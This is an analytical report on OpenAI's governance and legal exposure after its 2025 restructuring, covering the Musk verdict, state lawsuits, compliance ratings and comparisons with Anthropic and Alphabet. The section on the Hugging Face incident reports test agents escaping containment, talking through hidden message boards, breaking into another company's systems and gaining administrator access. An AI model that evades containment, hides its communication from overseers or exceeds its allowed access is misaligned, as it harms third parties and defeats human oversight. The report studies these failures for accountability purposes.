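The trial began on 27 April 2026. The jury heard 11 days of live testimony from more than 20 witnesses (Local News Matters, *The jury leaves us hanging*). Some of the testimony concerned safety, including Kolter's account of delayed models, but Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from arguing about whether AI was dangerous. She said there might one day be a trial about AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial" (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, 2026).

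The nine jurors first had to decide whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so his claim, filed in August 2024, was too late if the period had started before August 2021. Musk said the breach wasn't complete, or that he didn't know about it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. OpenAI pointed to the for-profit subsidiary it had created in 2019. Altman had sent Musk a draft of the announcement that March, and Musk had asked him to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the subsidiary.

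That exchange was strong evidence that Musk knew about the for-profit. It is less clear whether he knew of a breach, because in 2019 the nonprofit controlled the subsidiary and capped its investors' returns. A donor might reasonably have thought this structure fit the mission and objected only when it changed. Gonzalez Rogers had found the issue uncertain enough to leave to the jury.

On 18 May, after less than two hours, the jurors unanimously decided that Musk had sued too late. They found the claim against Microsoft late as well, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding and dismissed the claims from the bench, with a brief written ruling to follow. The verdict interrupted a remedies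 hearing, where Wazzan had been testifying for an hour about $134 billion in value that he traced to Musk's donations.

Both sides overstated the result. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision "substantive", which was right in that the jury had weighed evidence about what Musk knew and when. But he also presented it as a finding that OpenAI is a mission-driven nonprofit, which the jury never considered. Musk called the decision a "calendar technicality" and said Altman and Brockman had unquestionably stolen a charity, which the jury hadn't found.

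Musk's lawyers said they would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal would be difficult. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and the question of when Musk knew enough to sue is largely factual. Even a successful appeal would probably lead to a new trial, not a ruling that OpenAI had broken its mission.

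### What a timely plaintiff could still argue

No court has decided whether OpenAI breached a charitable trust, so another plaintiff could raise the question. If the same three-year limit applied to the October 2025 restructuring, a donor would have until about October 2028 to challenge it. The donor would need better evidence than Musk had that the donation came with conditions, ideally a signed agreement. OpenAI's accounts suggest that few such agreements exist. OpenAI would also point out that two attorneys general had reviewed the deal and chosen not to oppose it.

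Future donors could protect themselves by putting the conditions of their gifts in writing. In her March 2025 order, Gonzalez Rogers quoted a California decision under which courts will honour a donor's clear intention to make a gift conditional. But the Foundation's stock is worth close to $200 billion, so it has little need for new donations or reason to accept demanding terms.

A sitting director of the Foundation would have a much easier time, because a director doesn't have to prove anything about a gift and could sue over a new decision as soon as the board made it. But the director might still have trouble getting a drastic remedy. A lawyer named Lovell told California Insider that courts are "very reluctant to get into the underpinnings of corporations" and prefer to resolve a case with money if they can.

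### Lawsuits over unsafe products

People whom OpenAI's products have injured can sue without relying on charity law. Their injury gives them standing, and ordinary law on negligence and defective products gives them a claim. The wrongful-death suits that Ebrahim mentioned are examples. The plaintiffs have to show that the product was defective or that OpenAI was careless, and that this caused the harm. They don't have to show that OpenAI had promised to benefit humanity safely, and OpenAI couldn't defend itself by pointing out that its mission statement no longer includes that promise.

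These cases can change how OpenAI behaves, because damages and bad publicity are expensive. But a court that awards compensation to a family has no reason to examine the Foundation's control of OpenAI Group or the weight its directors gave to profit. The cases are also a poor way to deal with catastrophic risks, since someone normally has to be hurt before anyone can sue.

States can make similar claims. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, and its attorney general, James Uthmeier, called it the first state-led lawsuit against them (Fortune, 2026). Florida made consumer-protection, product-liability and negligence claims, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. It alleged that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as safe while concealing risks such as self-harm, violence and addiction. California filed its own lawsuit in November.

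### When a safety claim is deceptive

Laws against deceptive business practices are the most direct way to hold OpenAI to what it says about safety. A statement is generally deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, even if the company had no duty to make the statement and never put it in its certificate of incorporation. Among other things, Florida wants a court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to EPIC, a privacy group.

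By June, a coalition of state attorneys general was also investigating OpenAI, which said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). On 14 October, a group of attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

The same day, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic. These work like subpoenas and do not accuse a company of breaking the law. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. A source told her that the FTC also planned to make top executives testify. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas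 to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the agency was looking for possible consumer-protection violations. Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, reported that OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC".

The request for marketing materials relates most closely to the mission because it lets the FTC compare what OpenAI told customers with its internal documents. The agency can also act against unfair practices even if nobody made a false statement. This could matter if a model harmed people who had never read anything OpenAI wrote. The FTC has limited authority over nonprofits, but it can investigate OpenAI Group directly.

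A broad mission statement is weak evidence of deception. "Benefits all of humanity" expresses a hope, but courts usually expect a claim specific enough to be true or false, such as a statement that a chatbot has passed certain tests or is suitable for children. The old wording, "safely benefits humanity", was nearly as vague, and it appeared on a tax return that few customers would have read before signing up for ChatGPT. A regulator could use it as background to more specific promises, but would have trouble building a case on it.

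No pleading has been confirmed to cite the deletion of "safely". Musk's complaint could not have cited it, because he last amended the complaint in May 2025, six months before Altman signed the return. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Florida recounts the restructuring and the end of the profit caps in its complaint as part of its argument that OpenAI put market share and capital ahead of safety. The deletion would fit that argument, but Florida could win all its claims without it.

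## Did the safeguards work in the first year?

As far as the public can tell, OpenAI kept most of its formal commitments to California and Delaware, but those commitments did not prevent a serious safety failure. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code for developers. OpenAI has not said whether the Safety and Security Committee had a chance to stop the tests, and there is no public proof that any director put profit ahead of safety. California sued OpenAI in November under laws that apply to any business.

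### Twenty commitments, rated by critics

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments to the two states. The five people who signed the review work for two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, and consider the restructuring "a major loss for the public", so these are critics' ratings. They relied on public information, and "presumed compliant" means they saw no sign of a violation but couldn't confirm compliance. The last column of the table updates the review to early December 2026.

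| Commitment | Rating in September 2026 | Later developments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both headquarters stay in California | Compliant | – |
| The Foundation appoints and can remove OpenAI Group's directors | Compliant | – |
| Both entities have the same mission | Compliant | – |
| OpenAI Group publishes the OpenAI Charter | Compliant | – |
| The Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release | Compliant | – |
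| The Foundation's directors owe duties to the mission and the public | Presumed compliant | – |
| The Foundation holds charitable assets in California | Presumed compliant | – |
| OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's approval for certain major changes | Presumed compliant | – |
| The committee belongs to the Foundation and has an approval right | Presumed compliant | Paul Christiano joined the committee |
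| The committee's chair sits only on the Foundation's board | Presumed compliant | – |
| Leaders of both entities meet the attorneys general regularly | Presumed compliant | California accused OpenAI of obstructing its investigation |
| The Foundation gives 21 days' notice of certain changes | Presumed compliant | – |
| Directors on both boards take annual training | Presumed compliant | – |
| OpenAI keeps reducing risks to teens and others | Partially compliant | A group of attorneys general sued over chatbot safety |
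| OpenAI has conflict-of-interest policies and three independent committees | Uncertain | – |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Potentially noncompliant | California sued over the Hugging Face incident |
| OpenAI Group gives the Foundation the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | – |
| Most of OpenAI Group's directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | – |
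| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board within a year | To be determined | Apparently met by Christiano's appointment |
| OpenAI Group publishes an annual report on the mission | To be determined | No report known |

The critics rated OpenAI compliant on five of the 20 commitments and presumed it compliant on eight more. The regular meetings are one of the presumed cases, because nobody outside OpenAI and the two states knows whether they take place.

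Two of the three "potentially noncompliant" ratings are weaker than they sound. By the review's own account, most of OpenAI's directors are independent if only employees and managers are ruled out, since Altman is the only one on the board. OpenAI Group promised the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, so it might not have broken that promise if the Foundation never asked for more. The third rating, on the safety-and-security clause, depends largely on the Hugging Face incident.

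The OpenAI Report Card, a web page from October 2026, is harsher. It is unclear who publishes it, but its authors sent California's attorney general a letter in May 2026 about the overlap between the two boards, so they are evidently campaigning on the issue. The Report Card concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It notes that Christiano was appointed only about six weeks before the deadline for a second Foundation-only director.

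Some of the Report Card's claims go too far. It says the agreement and the law require OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profits, but OpenAI Group has to do so only on safety and security. Its summary says OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but the closures it describes took place over about two years. It also treats the new wording on the tax return as a change to the nonprofit's mission, although the purpose in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation stayed the same.

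The Report Card is more useful on conflicts of interest, where it draws on documents from Musk's lawsuit. About two months after the California agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held personal stakes. Altman also had a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which was in talks to sell power to OpenAI. The Report Card calls this a pattern of self-dealing. A director's stake doesn't prove that a contract was unfair or that the director helped approve it. But D'Angelo was also on the Safety and Security Committee, and OpenAI has not published the details of the conflict-of-interest policy that the agreement requires. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares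 to the public.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI was training and testing experimental models with strong hacking abilities. It ran them as agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, in closed environments meant to isolate them from the internet and each other. The agents escaped, and OpenAI's staff saw several warning signs before the attack. The dates in this table come mostly from Not For Private Gain, which compiled them from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports.

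| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 May | Agents start exchanging messages on an improvised message board. A team at OpenAI notices during May but doesn't understand the significance. |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to an evaluation but advise that stopping it "was not required". |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server. OpenAI's repair also wipes the message board. |
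| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations. Around this time the agents find another way to communicate. |
| About 11 July | Agents attack Hugging Face over a weekend. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the attack, which it has reported to law enforcement. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible. |

About 1,200 agents took part in the unauthorised communication and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack, which involved over 17,000 actions. They took some of Hugging Face's internal credentials and copied several private collections of its code. Agents also gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's research systems.

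OpenAI didn't realise for about a week that its models were behind the attack. According to the California Attorney General's November complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI has monitors that check an agent's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it acknowledged that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

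OpenAI had also been losing safety staff. According to the Report Card, OpenAI closed its preparedness team just before the incident. The head of safety systems announced that he was leaving days before the attack. Both facts make it harder to argue that OpenAI was giving the problem its full attention, though neither shows that a fuller team would have stopped the agents.

OpenAI's main defence is that other companies have the same problem. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the state's lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). Models from Anthropic and Meta did break into other organisations' systems during tests. But according to Not For Private Gain, those incidents happened because an outside vendor set up the tests incorrectly, whereas OpenAI's agents broke out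 of an environment designed to contain them. OpenAI was also the only one of the three to notice signs of the problem early and then fail to fix it. The defence is a reasonable explanation of why such incidents happen, but not of the decisions of 27 June and 7 July.

### Did directors put profit first?

The incident was a serious safety failure, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone violated the safety-and-security clause. To prove a violation, an attorney general would have to show that directors considered something besides the mission when making a decision about safety.

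Staff seem to have made the decisions in the timeline. OpenAI has not said that any director knew about the message board in May, the advice of 27 June or the restart on 7 July. If none did, no director weighed profit against safety at those points. The staff may have been in a hurry for commercial reasons, but they may also have believed that they had repaired the environment. Their motives are also harder to judge because a company tests a model's hacking ability partly to find out how dangerous it is.

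Not For Private Gain wrote that the incident "call[s] into question" whether OpenAI Group was giving safety enough priority, but rated the company only "potentially" noncompliant. That rating seems right on the public evidence, because the quick restart after a server crash could have resulted from commercial pressure, overconfidence or poor communication between teams.

Directors can also fail in their duties without thinking about profit. Delaware courts expect a board to try in good faith to set up a system for reporting serious risks to it. If OpenAI Group's directors had no such system for dangerous tests, or ignored its reports, that would be a failure of oversight whatever their motives. The Foundation's directors could face a similar complaint over the work of the Safety and Security Committee.

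A dispute of this kind would depend on records that OpenAI hasn't published, such as the minutes of both boards and managers' messages to the committee. Critics can therefore make a much stronger case about what went wrong than about why it happened.

### What the committee knew

When OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, it said that the committee would oversee its investigation. It has made nothing else public about the committee's role, including whether the committee knew about the earlier failures, approved the restart or demanded changes afterwards.

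Either answer about the restart would be uncomfortable for OpenAI. If the committee knew that agents had escaped and crashed a server, it let the tests continue with too little protection. If it didn't know, managers failed to tell the committee overseeing safety about a problem that had lasted nearly two months. The committee's members would be less to blame in the second case, since they serve part-time and may have no staff of their own.

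The second answer could have an innocent explanation. Before the attack, the staff who saw the message board didn't understand what it meant, so they may not have thought it worth reporting to their own managers, let alone to the committee. This explanation is weaker by 4 July, because responders had already linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and agents had crashed a server.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

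OpenAI slowed some of its work after the incident. On 18 August it said it required its strictest security safeguards for work involving Astra, its next major model, and that many training and testing jobs would stay paused until they met the new standard. On 26 August it published a technical report on the incident, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published the results of an independent investigation the same day.

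These pauses are some evidence that OpenAI was willing to accept costs for safety, since delaying a major model can be expensive. But the pauses were fairly short for some of the work. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, ten days after the announcement.

On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra's hacking abilities "Critical", the first time it had given any model that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that such a model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising safeguards for this level of danger rather than first updating its Preparedness Framework to set them out.

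OpenAI released Astra later in September, and that month also disclosed several other safety incidents and set up a process for reporting them. On 23 September, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI would slow down and that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). A company can slow its research and still release a finished model, but the timing makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much Altman's promise changed.

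OpenAI also asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, for stronger state safety rules, including shutdown controls and independent audits. The Report Card notes that OpenAI's own reforms remain voluntary in the meantime. The most concrete may be the evaluations by outside researchers, which OpenAI announced on 16 November, the same day California filed its lawsuit. The evaluations have rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

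### California's investigation and lawsuit

Bonta's office announced in early September that it was investigating the Hugging Face incident. It sent OpenAI subpoenas and, on 16 November, sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. Delaware's Department of Justice opened its own investigation after the attack.

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it kept such tests under strict control. The complaint describes the attack on Hugging Face as "entirely foreseeable". It lists other targets of OpenAI's agents, including databases of widely used code and foreign government databases containing health information. It also reports that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's opening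 pages don't specify how serious most of these cases were, and a brief escape that harmed nobody is very different from the Hugging Face attack.

According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes some protections when it experiments with its models. This can be reasonable, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. But without those protections, it becomes more important to isolate the test and have people monitor it, and the state says OpenAI neglected both.

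The caption of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the law on public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms or endangers the community, such as pollution. Neither is charity law, and the opening allegations don't mention the mission, the directors' duties or the California agreement. They treat safe development as a responsibility OpenAI has "like any business".

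California lets an unfair-competition claim rest on the violation of another law, so charity law could in principle still become part of the case, but the state has not presented the case that way. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a lawsuit over "cybersecurity incidents". The complaint names no individual directors, although it allows defendants to be added.

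One accusation does resemble a violation of the safety-and-security clause. In its complaint, the state blames the attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". If OpenAI Group's directors had knowingly made safety decisions on that basis, they would have violated the certificate of incorporation. But a company can have such a culture without its directors choosing it, and the state can win on nuisance without proving what any director considered.

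This probably explains part of the appeal of ordinary law. Ordinary law also lets the state sue OpenAI Group directly, whereas a charity case would have to start with the Foundation. A charity case might also have drawn attention to the state's own settlement. In October 2025 the California Attorney General said the concessions he had won ensured that "safety will be prioritized", but a year later he accused OpenAI of repeatedly doing the opposite.

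The state wants the court to order an end to the dangerous practices and impose civil penalties. The complaint's title lists penalties and "other equitable relief", not the monetary damages Barmann reported. Penalties punish a defendant but, unlike damages, don't compensate anyone for a loss, so Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own case to recover its costs.

If California wins, the court will have found that OpenAI endangered or misled the public, but not that it abandoned its mission. The case could still help someone enforce the mission later, because the two sides will have to exchange evidence. Internal messages could show who approved the restart on 7 July and what the Safety and Security Committee knew, which might give an attorney general the basis for a claim against the Foundation's directors.

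The lawsuit also raises doubts about how well the California agreement keeps the state informed. OpenAI had promised quarterly meetings, but the attorney general's office still had to use subpoenas, and it accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents the company knew about. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to do so. Whichever account of the investigation is correct, the regular meetings didn't give the state everything it wanted.

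### The missing annual report

OpenAI Group doesn't appear to have published its first annual report on the mission by early December 2026. Not For Private Gain found none when it finished its review in September. OpenAI may have published a report that attracted little attention.

If the year is counted from the closing of the restructuring, the report was due around 28 October. But the agreement requires reports "at least annually", which OpenAI could interpret as once per calendar year, giving it until the end of December. That interpretation is plausible for a first report, since a company normally reports on a year after it ends, but it would be a poor excuse for much further delay. The agreement was meant to let the public check OpenAI's progress, and the first year is the most important one to check so far.

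The incident made the report more important. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain how managers told the Safety and Security Committee about each failure and how the committee responded. It also requested figures for the committee's funding and staff, so that the public could compare them from year to year. It asked for examples of conflicts between the two roles of directors who sit on both boards, and asked whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers.

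OpenAI could leave most of this out and still comply. It committed to demonstrating "progress" towards the mission, and a report full of medical discoveries and new users might satisfy a court. OpenAI may also have good reasons to omit some details while California's lawsuit is under way, because its lawyers will not want to publish statements that the state could use against it. But they would have little reason to object to naming a committee's members or giving its budget.

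### How much has the Foundation spent?

The Foundation has published more about its grants than about its oversight of the company. Its largest promise is an initial $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) said in March 2026 that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. That money also covers programmes on jobs and communities, so only part of it counts towards the $25 billion.

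The Foundation awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, according to a New York Times report on its latest tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). This was more than five times what it gave in 2024, but only 0.16 percent of the $25 billion commitment.

| Amount | What it is | Share of $25 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
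| $41 million | Grants awarded in 2025 | 0.16% |
| $1 billion | Planned minimum for the year from March 2026 | 4%, if all of it counted |
| $25 billion | Initial commitment, with no deadline in the March update | 100% |

At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would need 25 years to meet the commitment. It presumably intends to speed up, since Taylor said it would "quickly ramp up" in the first year. It is hard to tell whether the Foundation is on course for the first $1 billion. In October 2026 its home page listed recent work on public health data, weather and farming forecasts for smallholders, and voice technology, but gave no total for the year's spending.

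The same tax filing valued the Foundation's assets at $167 billion at the end of 2025, which made it the largest charity in the United States. About $140.2 billion of this was equity in OpenAI Group. The other $26.8 billion was rights to further shares, probably the warrant it received in the restructuring. If so, this is the first public estimate of the warrant's value, although it depends heavily on assumptions about the share price over the next 15 years.

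Not For Private Gain criticised the pace of the OpenAI Foundation's spending. Spending $1 billion would use half a percent of a $200 billion stake. Private foundations in the United States generally have to spend about 5 percent of their assets each year, which would be $10 billion. The OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation, so the rule doesn't apply to it. The critics thought the pace was especially slow for an organisation whose leaders expect AGI soon.

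The Foundation has reasonable grounds for starting slowly. Nearly all its wealth is stock in an unlisted company, which is harder to give to a hospital or laboratory than cash. It also had almost no full-time staff until March, and spending billions before hiring people who can judge applications would waste a lot of money. These reasons will become less convincing if OpenAI goes public and the Foundation can sell its stock.

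In June the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, which helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be contributing as businesses, and Not For Private Gain worried that the charity was paying for something OpenAI Group would otherwise have funded itself. The work may well be useful, but if OpenAI Group would have paid for it anyway, the Foundation's contribution has mainly saved the company's stockholders money.

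Safety grants raise a similar concern. The Foundation plans to support independent testing of AI models and stronger industry standards, and it has put Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, in charge of that programme. Zaremba knows the subject well, but an organisation that tests OpenAI's models might hesitate to publish a damaging result if it hoped for another grant from his programme. Three of the five senior hires that Taylor announced in March had previously worked at OpenAI.

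Taylor's update describes two purposes for the Foundation: helping people use AI to solve hard problems, and preparing society for the challenges AI creates. It doesn't mention overseeing OpenAI Group, although the agreements with both states depend on the Foundation to do so. Spending all $25 billion well would not by itself provide that oversight.

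## What would bind a company to a public mission more firmly?

OpenAI would find it harder to neglect its mission if most of the people who choose OpenAI Group's directors were not directors themselves, and if a statute set the minimum content of its safety promises. Anthropic has independent trustees who elect most of its board, but they have less power over the company than the Foundation has over OpenAI Group. California can penalise a developer under SB 53 for breaking its published safety framework, but the developer writes the framework.

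### A nonprofit as majority owner

Ebrahim offers two earlier conversions as better models than OpenAI's. When Health Net, a nonprofit health plan in California, became a for-profit insurer in 1992, regulators required it to transfer 80 percent of its equity to a separate health foundation. The Philadelphia Inquirer became a public benefit corporation in 2016 and belongs to a nonprofit, the Lenfest Institute.

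In the Health Net conversion, the public mainly got a better price. The health foundation's share was three times the 26 percent that the OpenAI Foundation received. Ebrahim adds that the health foundation had majority control, but a large stake brings control only if the shares carry votes, and he doesn't mention any duty that kept the insurer working for the public. Health Net's regulators also had an easier task than Bonta and Jennings, because a nonprofit has no owners with a prior claim to its equity. By 2025 OpenAI's investors already had contractual claims to its profits. If the Foundation had taken 80 percent of a $500 billion company, everyone else would have shared $100 billion, less than Microsoft's stake alone was worth.

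The Inquirer's structure is closer to what OpenAI's critics want. Its owner exists to support journalism, so the directors face no outside stockholders who might sue over profits or vote to change the arrangement. Ebrahim says the structure also lets the newspaper attract investment. But the newspaper could not sell much stock without bringing back the conflict with stockholders that it now avoids, and OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round by selling stock.

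### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began as a Delaware public benefit corporation and was never a charity. It later added a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The public benefit in its certificate of incorporation is to build advanced AI "responsibly" and for humanity's long-term good. "Responsibly" describes how the company should work, which OpenAI's mission sentence doesn't do. But Anthropic's directors only have to balance that benefit against other interests, and the summary in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, mentions no exception for safety.

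*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors, although one of those seats needs a further approval. A special share held by the seven founders carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, which is enough to fill the other three seats. The trustees choose their own successors, as the Foundation's directors do. But unlike most of those directors, they don't sit on the company's board, so they could dismiss a director without removing one of their own members. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company, and a rising share price wouldn't give them more money to spend.

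Anthropic's trustees have narrower powers than the Foundation, however. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. This contradicts *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026), which said the trust could delay or stop a model's release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does have that power, and two of its members are AI experts. The four trustees described in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

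A power to appoint directors also does little if nobody uses it. One of the trust's four board seats fell vacant in May 2026 and was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The trust had therefore chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive could break a tie.

Public investors can undo almost nothing, since the filing warns that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. Amazon and Google, with 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the stock after the offering, hold shares with no general vote. Suppliers have contractual rights over financing and unpaid rent that could give them influence their shares don't, although Zinner points out that having these rights doesn't show they have used that influence.

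Anthropic's insiders are a bigger threat to the trust. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The founders' special share lapses if the group that holds it has fewer than three founders for 90 days, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company after that. OpenAI has a similar weakness because the Foundation's board, most of whose members are also OpenAI Group directors, can give up the Foundation's Class N stock.

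Because Anthropic's stock is listed, stockholders need to own only $2 million of the stock to sue over the balancing duty, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price of $83. But no attorney general can hold Anthropic's directors to a charity's purpose, as the attorneys general of California and Delaware can with the Foundation's directors. The law professor Ann Lipton told The Verge, as quoted by Tangermann, that the trust and the founders hold the real power and that people can only decide whether to trust them.

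### Alphabet and the ordinary corporation

The AI laboratory Google DeepMind also says its mission is to benefit humanity, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit corporation. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held most of the votes through shares with ten votes each. Alphabet's directors have no legal duty to the laboratory's mission, and Google could rewrite it without asking a trust, a foundation or an attorney general.

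| | OpenAI Group | Anthropic | Alphabet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints the directors | The Foundation | The trust elects four of seven, and the founders' share decides the rest | Stockholders, with most votes held by two founders |
| What the directors must pursue | A balance of interests, but only the mission on safety and security | A balance of interests | The company's long-term value to stockholders |
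| Who can sue over the mission | Stockholders with 2 percent; attorneys general can sue the Foundation's directors | Stockholders with $2 million of stock | Nobody |
| What investors can undo | They can remove some directors, but the Foundation can replace them | Almost nothing, unless the founders and employees act together | Whatever the founders support |

OpenAI's column lists the strongest duties and the most enforcers. The main weakness of OpenAI's structure is that the same people sit on both boards. The two states could have prevented this without changing anything else in the structure.

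### Does money always win?

Lévesque, whose study the AI Now Institute published in November 2026, doubts that any of these differences matter much. She compares the three companies' legal structures, including the changes to OpenAI's, examines what the companies did, and considers ways to enforce their missions. She finds that all three resolve any tensions in favour of financial interest, because the cost of building AI forces them to keep investors satisfied.

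There is a lot of evidence for that pressure. OpenAI gave up its profit caps to raise money. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and its contracts require it to pay about $70.7 billion over the next 12 months. A company with bills like that needs income even if its investors have no votes. Pressure from staff can also defeat formal power, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* when discussing Altman's return in 2023. Anthropic's trustees might face a similar revolt if their directors dismissed its chief executive.

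But financial pressure doesn't prove that companies always put money first, and Lévesque's own introduction also makes the weaker claim that it is "unclear" whether the companies have the right incentives. Kolter testified that OpenAI's committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and OpenAI paused many training and testing jobs after the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's October filing as a sign that the company would not slow down alone. But on 30 November, eleven days after Lévesque published her study, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

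These sacrifices were modest, and some may have served the companies' long-term interests, but they are still evidence against a rule with no exceptions. A better test would be a decision in which a company clearly gave up a great deal for safety and gained no commercial advantage, but outsiders rarely know enough about a decision to tell whether it qualifies.

Even if Lévesque is right about all three companies, structure may still matter. Alphabet's directors are supposed to favour stockholders in the long run, so finding that they do is no surprise. The other two companies' structures let directors put the public first but require it only on safety at OpenAI. The study is therefore good evidence that permission isn't enough, but much weaker evidence about a company whose directors had to put the mission first in every decision and answered to a separate body that could sue them.

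### A promise with a penalty

A statute can bind a company no matter who sits on its board. California can penalise a developer under SB 53 without proving a director's motives, and investors can't vote to repeal the law.

OpenAI has a voluntary safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 it published a narrower one, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI. Not For Private Gain compared the two and found that several promises in the voluntary document were missing or weaker in the enforceable one.

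| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model reaches a "critical" level of ability in biology or chemistry, hacking or AI research | OpenAI stops developing it further | No equivalent promise |
| Outside experts | They evaluate models and stress-test safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Judging dangers and safeguards | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is responsible | No equivalent promise |
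| Models that only OpenAI uses | Covered | Mostly not covered |

The first row mattered when OpenAI rated Astra's hacking abilities "critical" without first updating the Preparedness Framework. Nobody could fine OpenAI under SB 53 merely for breaking a promise in that voluntary document, but California could have sought a penalty if the same promise had been in the Frontier Governance Framework.

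The last row is just as important, because the Hugging Face attack happened while OpenAI was testing unreleased models. A framework that mostly covers released models would be a poor basis for penalising that failure, and California sued under broader laws instead.

Not For Private Gain argues that the narrower document casts serious doubt on OpenAI's commitment to the promises it left out. A more ordinary explanation is that lawyers advise any company to promise less when breaking a promise can lead to a fine. OpenAI also kept the Preparedness Framework in force. Either way, a law that punishes companies only for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to make fewer. Some critics have already claimed that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, violated California's AI safety laws, and a company facing such claims will probably word its promises even more carefully.

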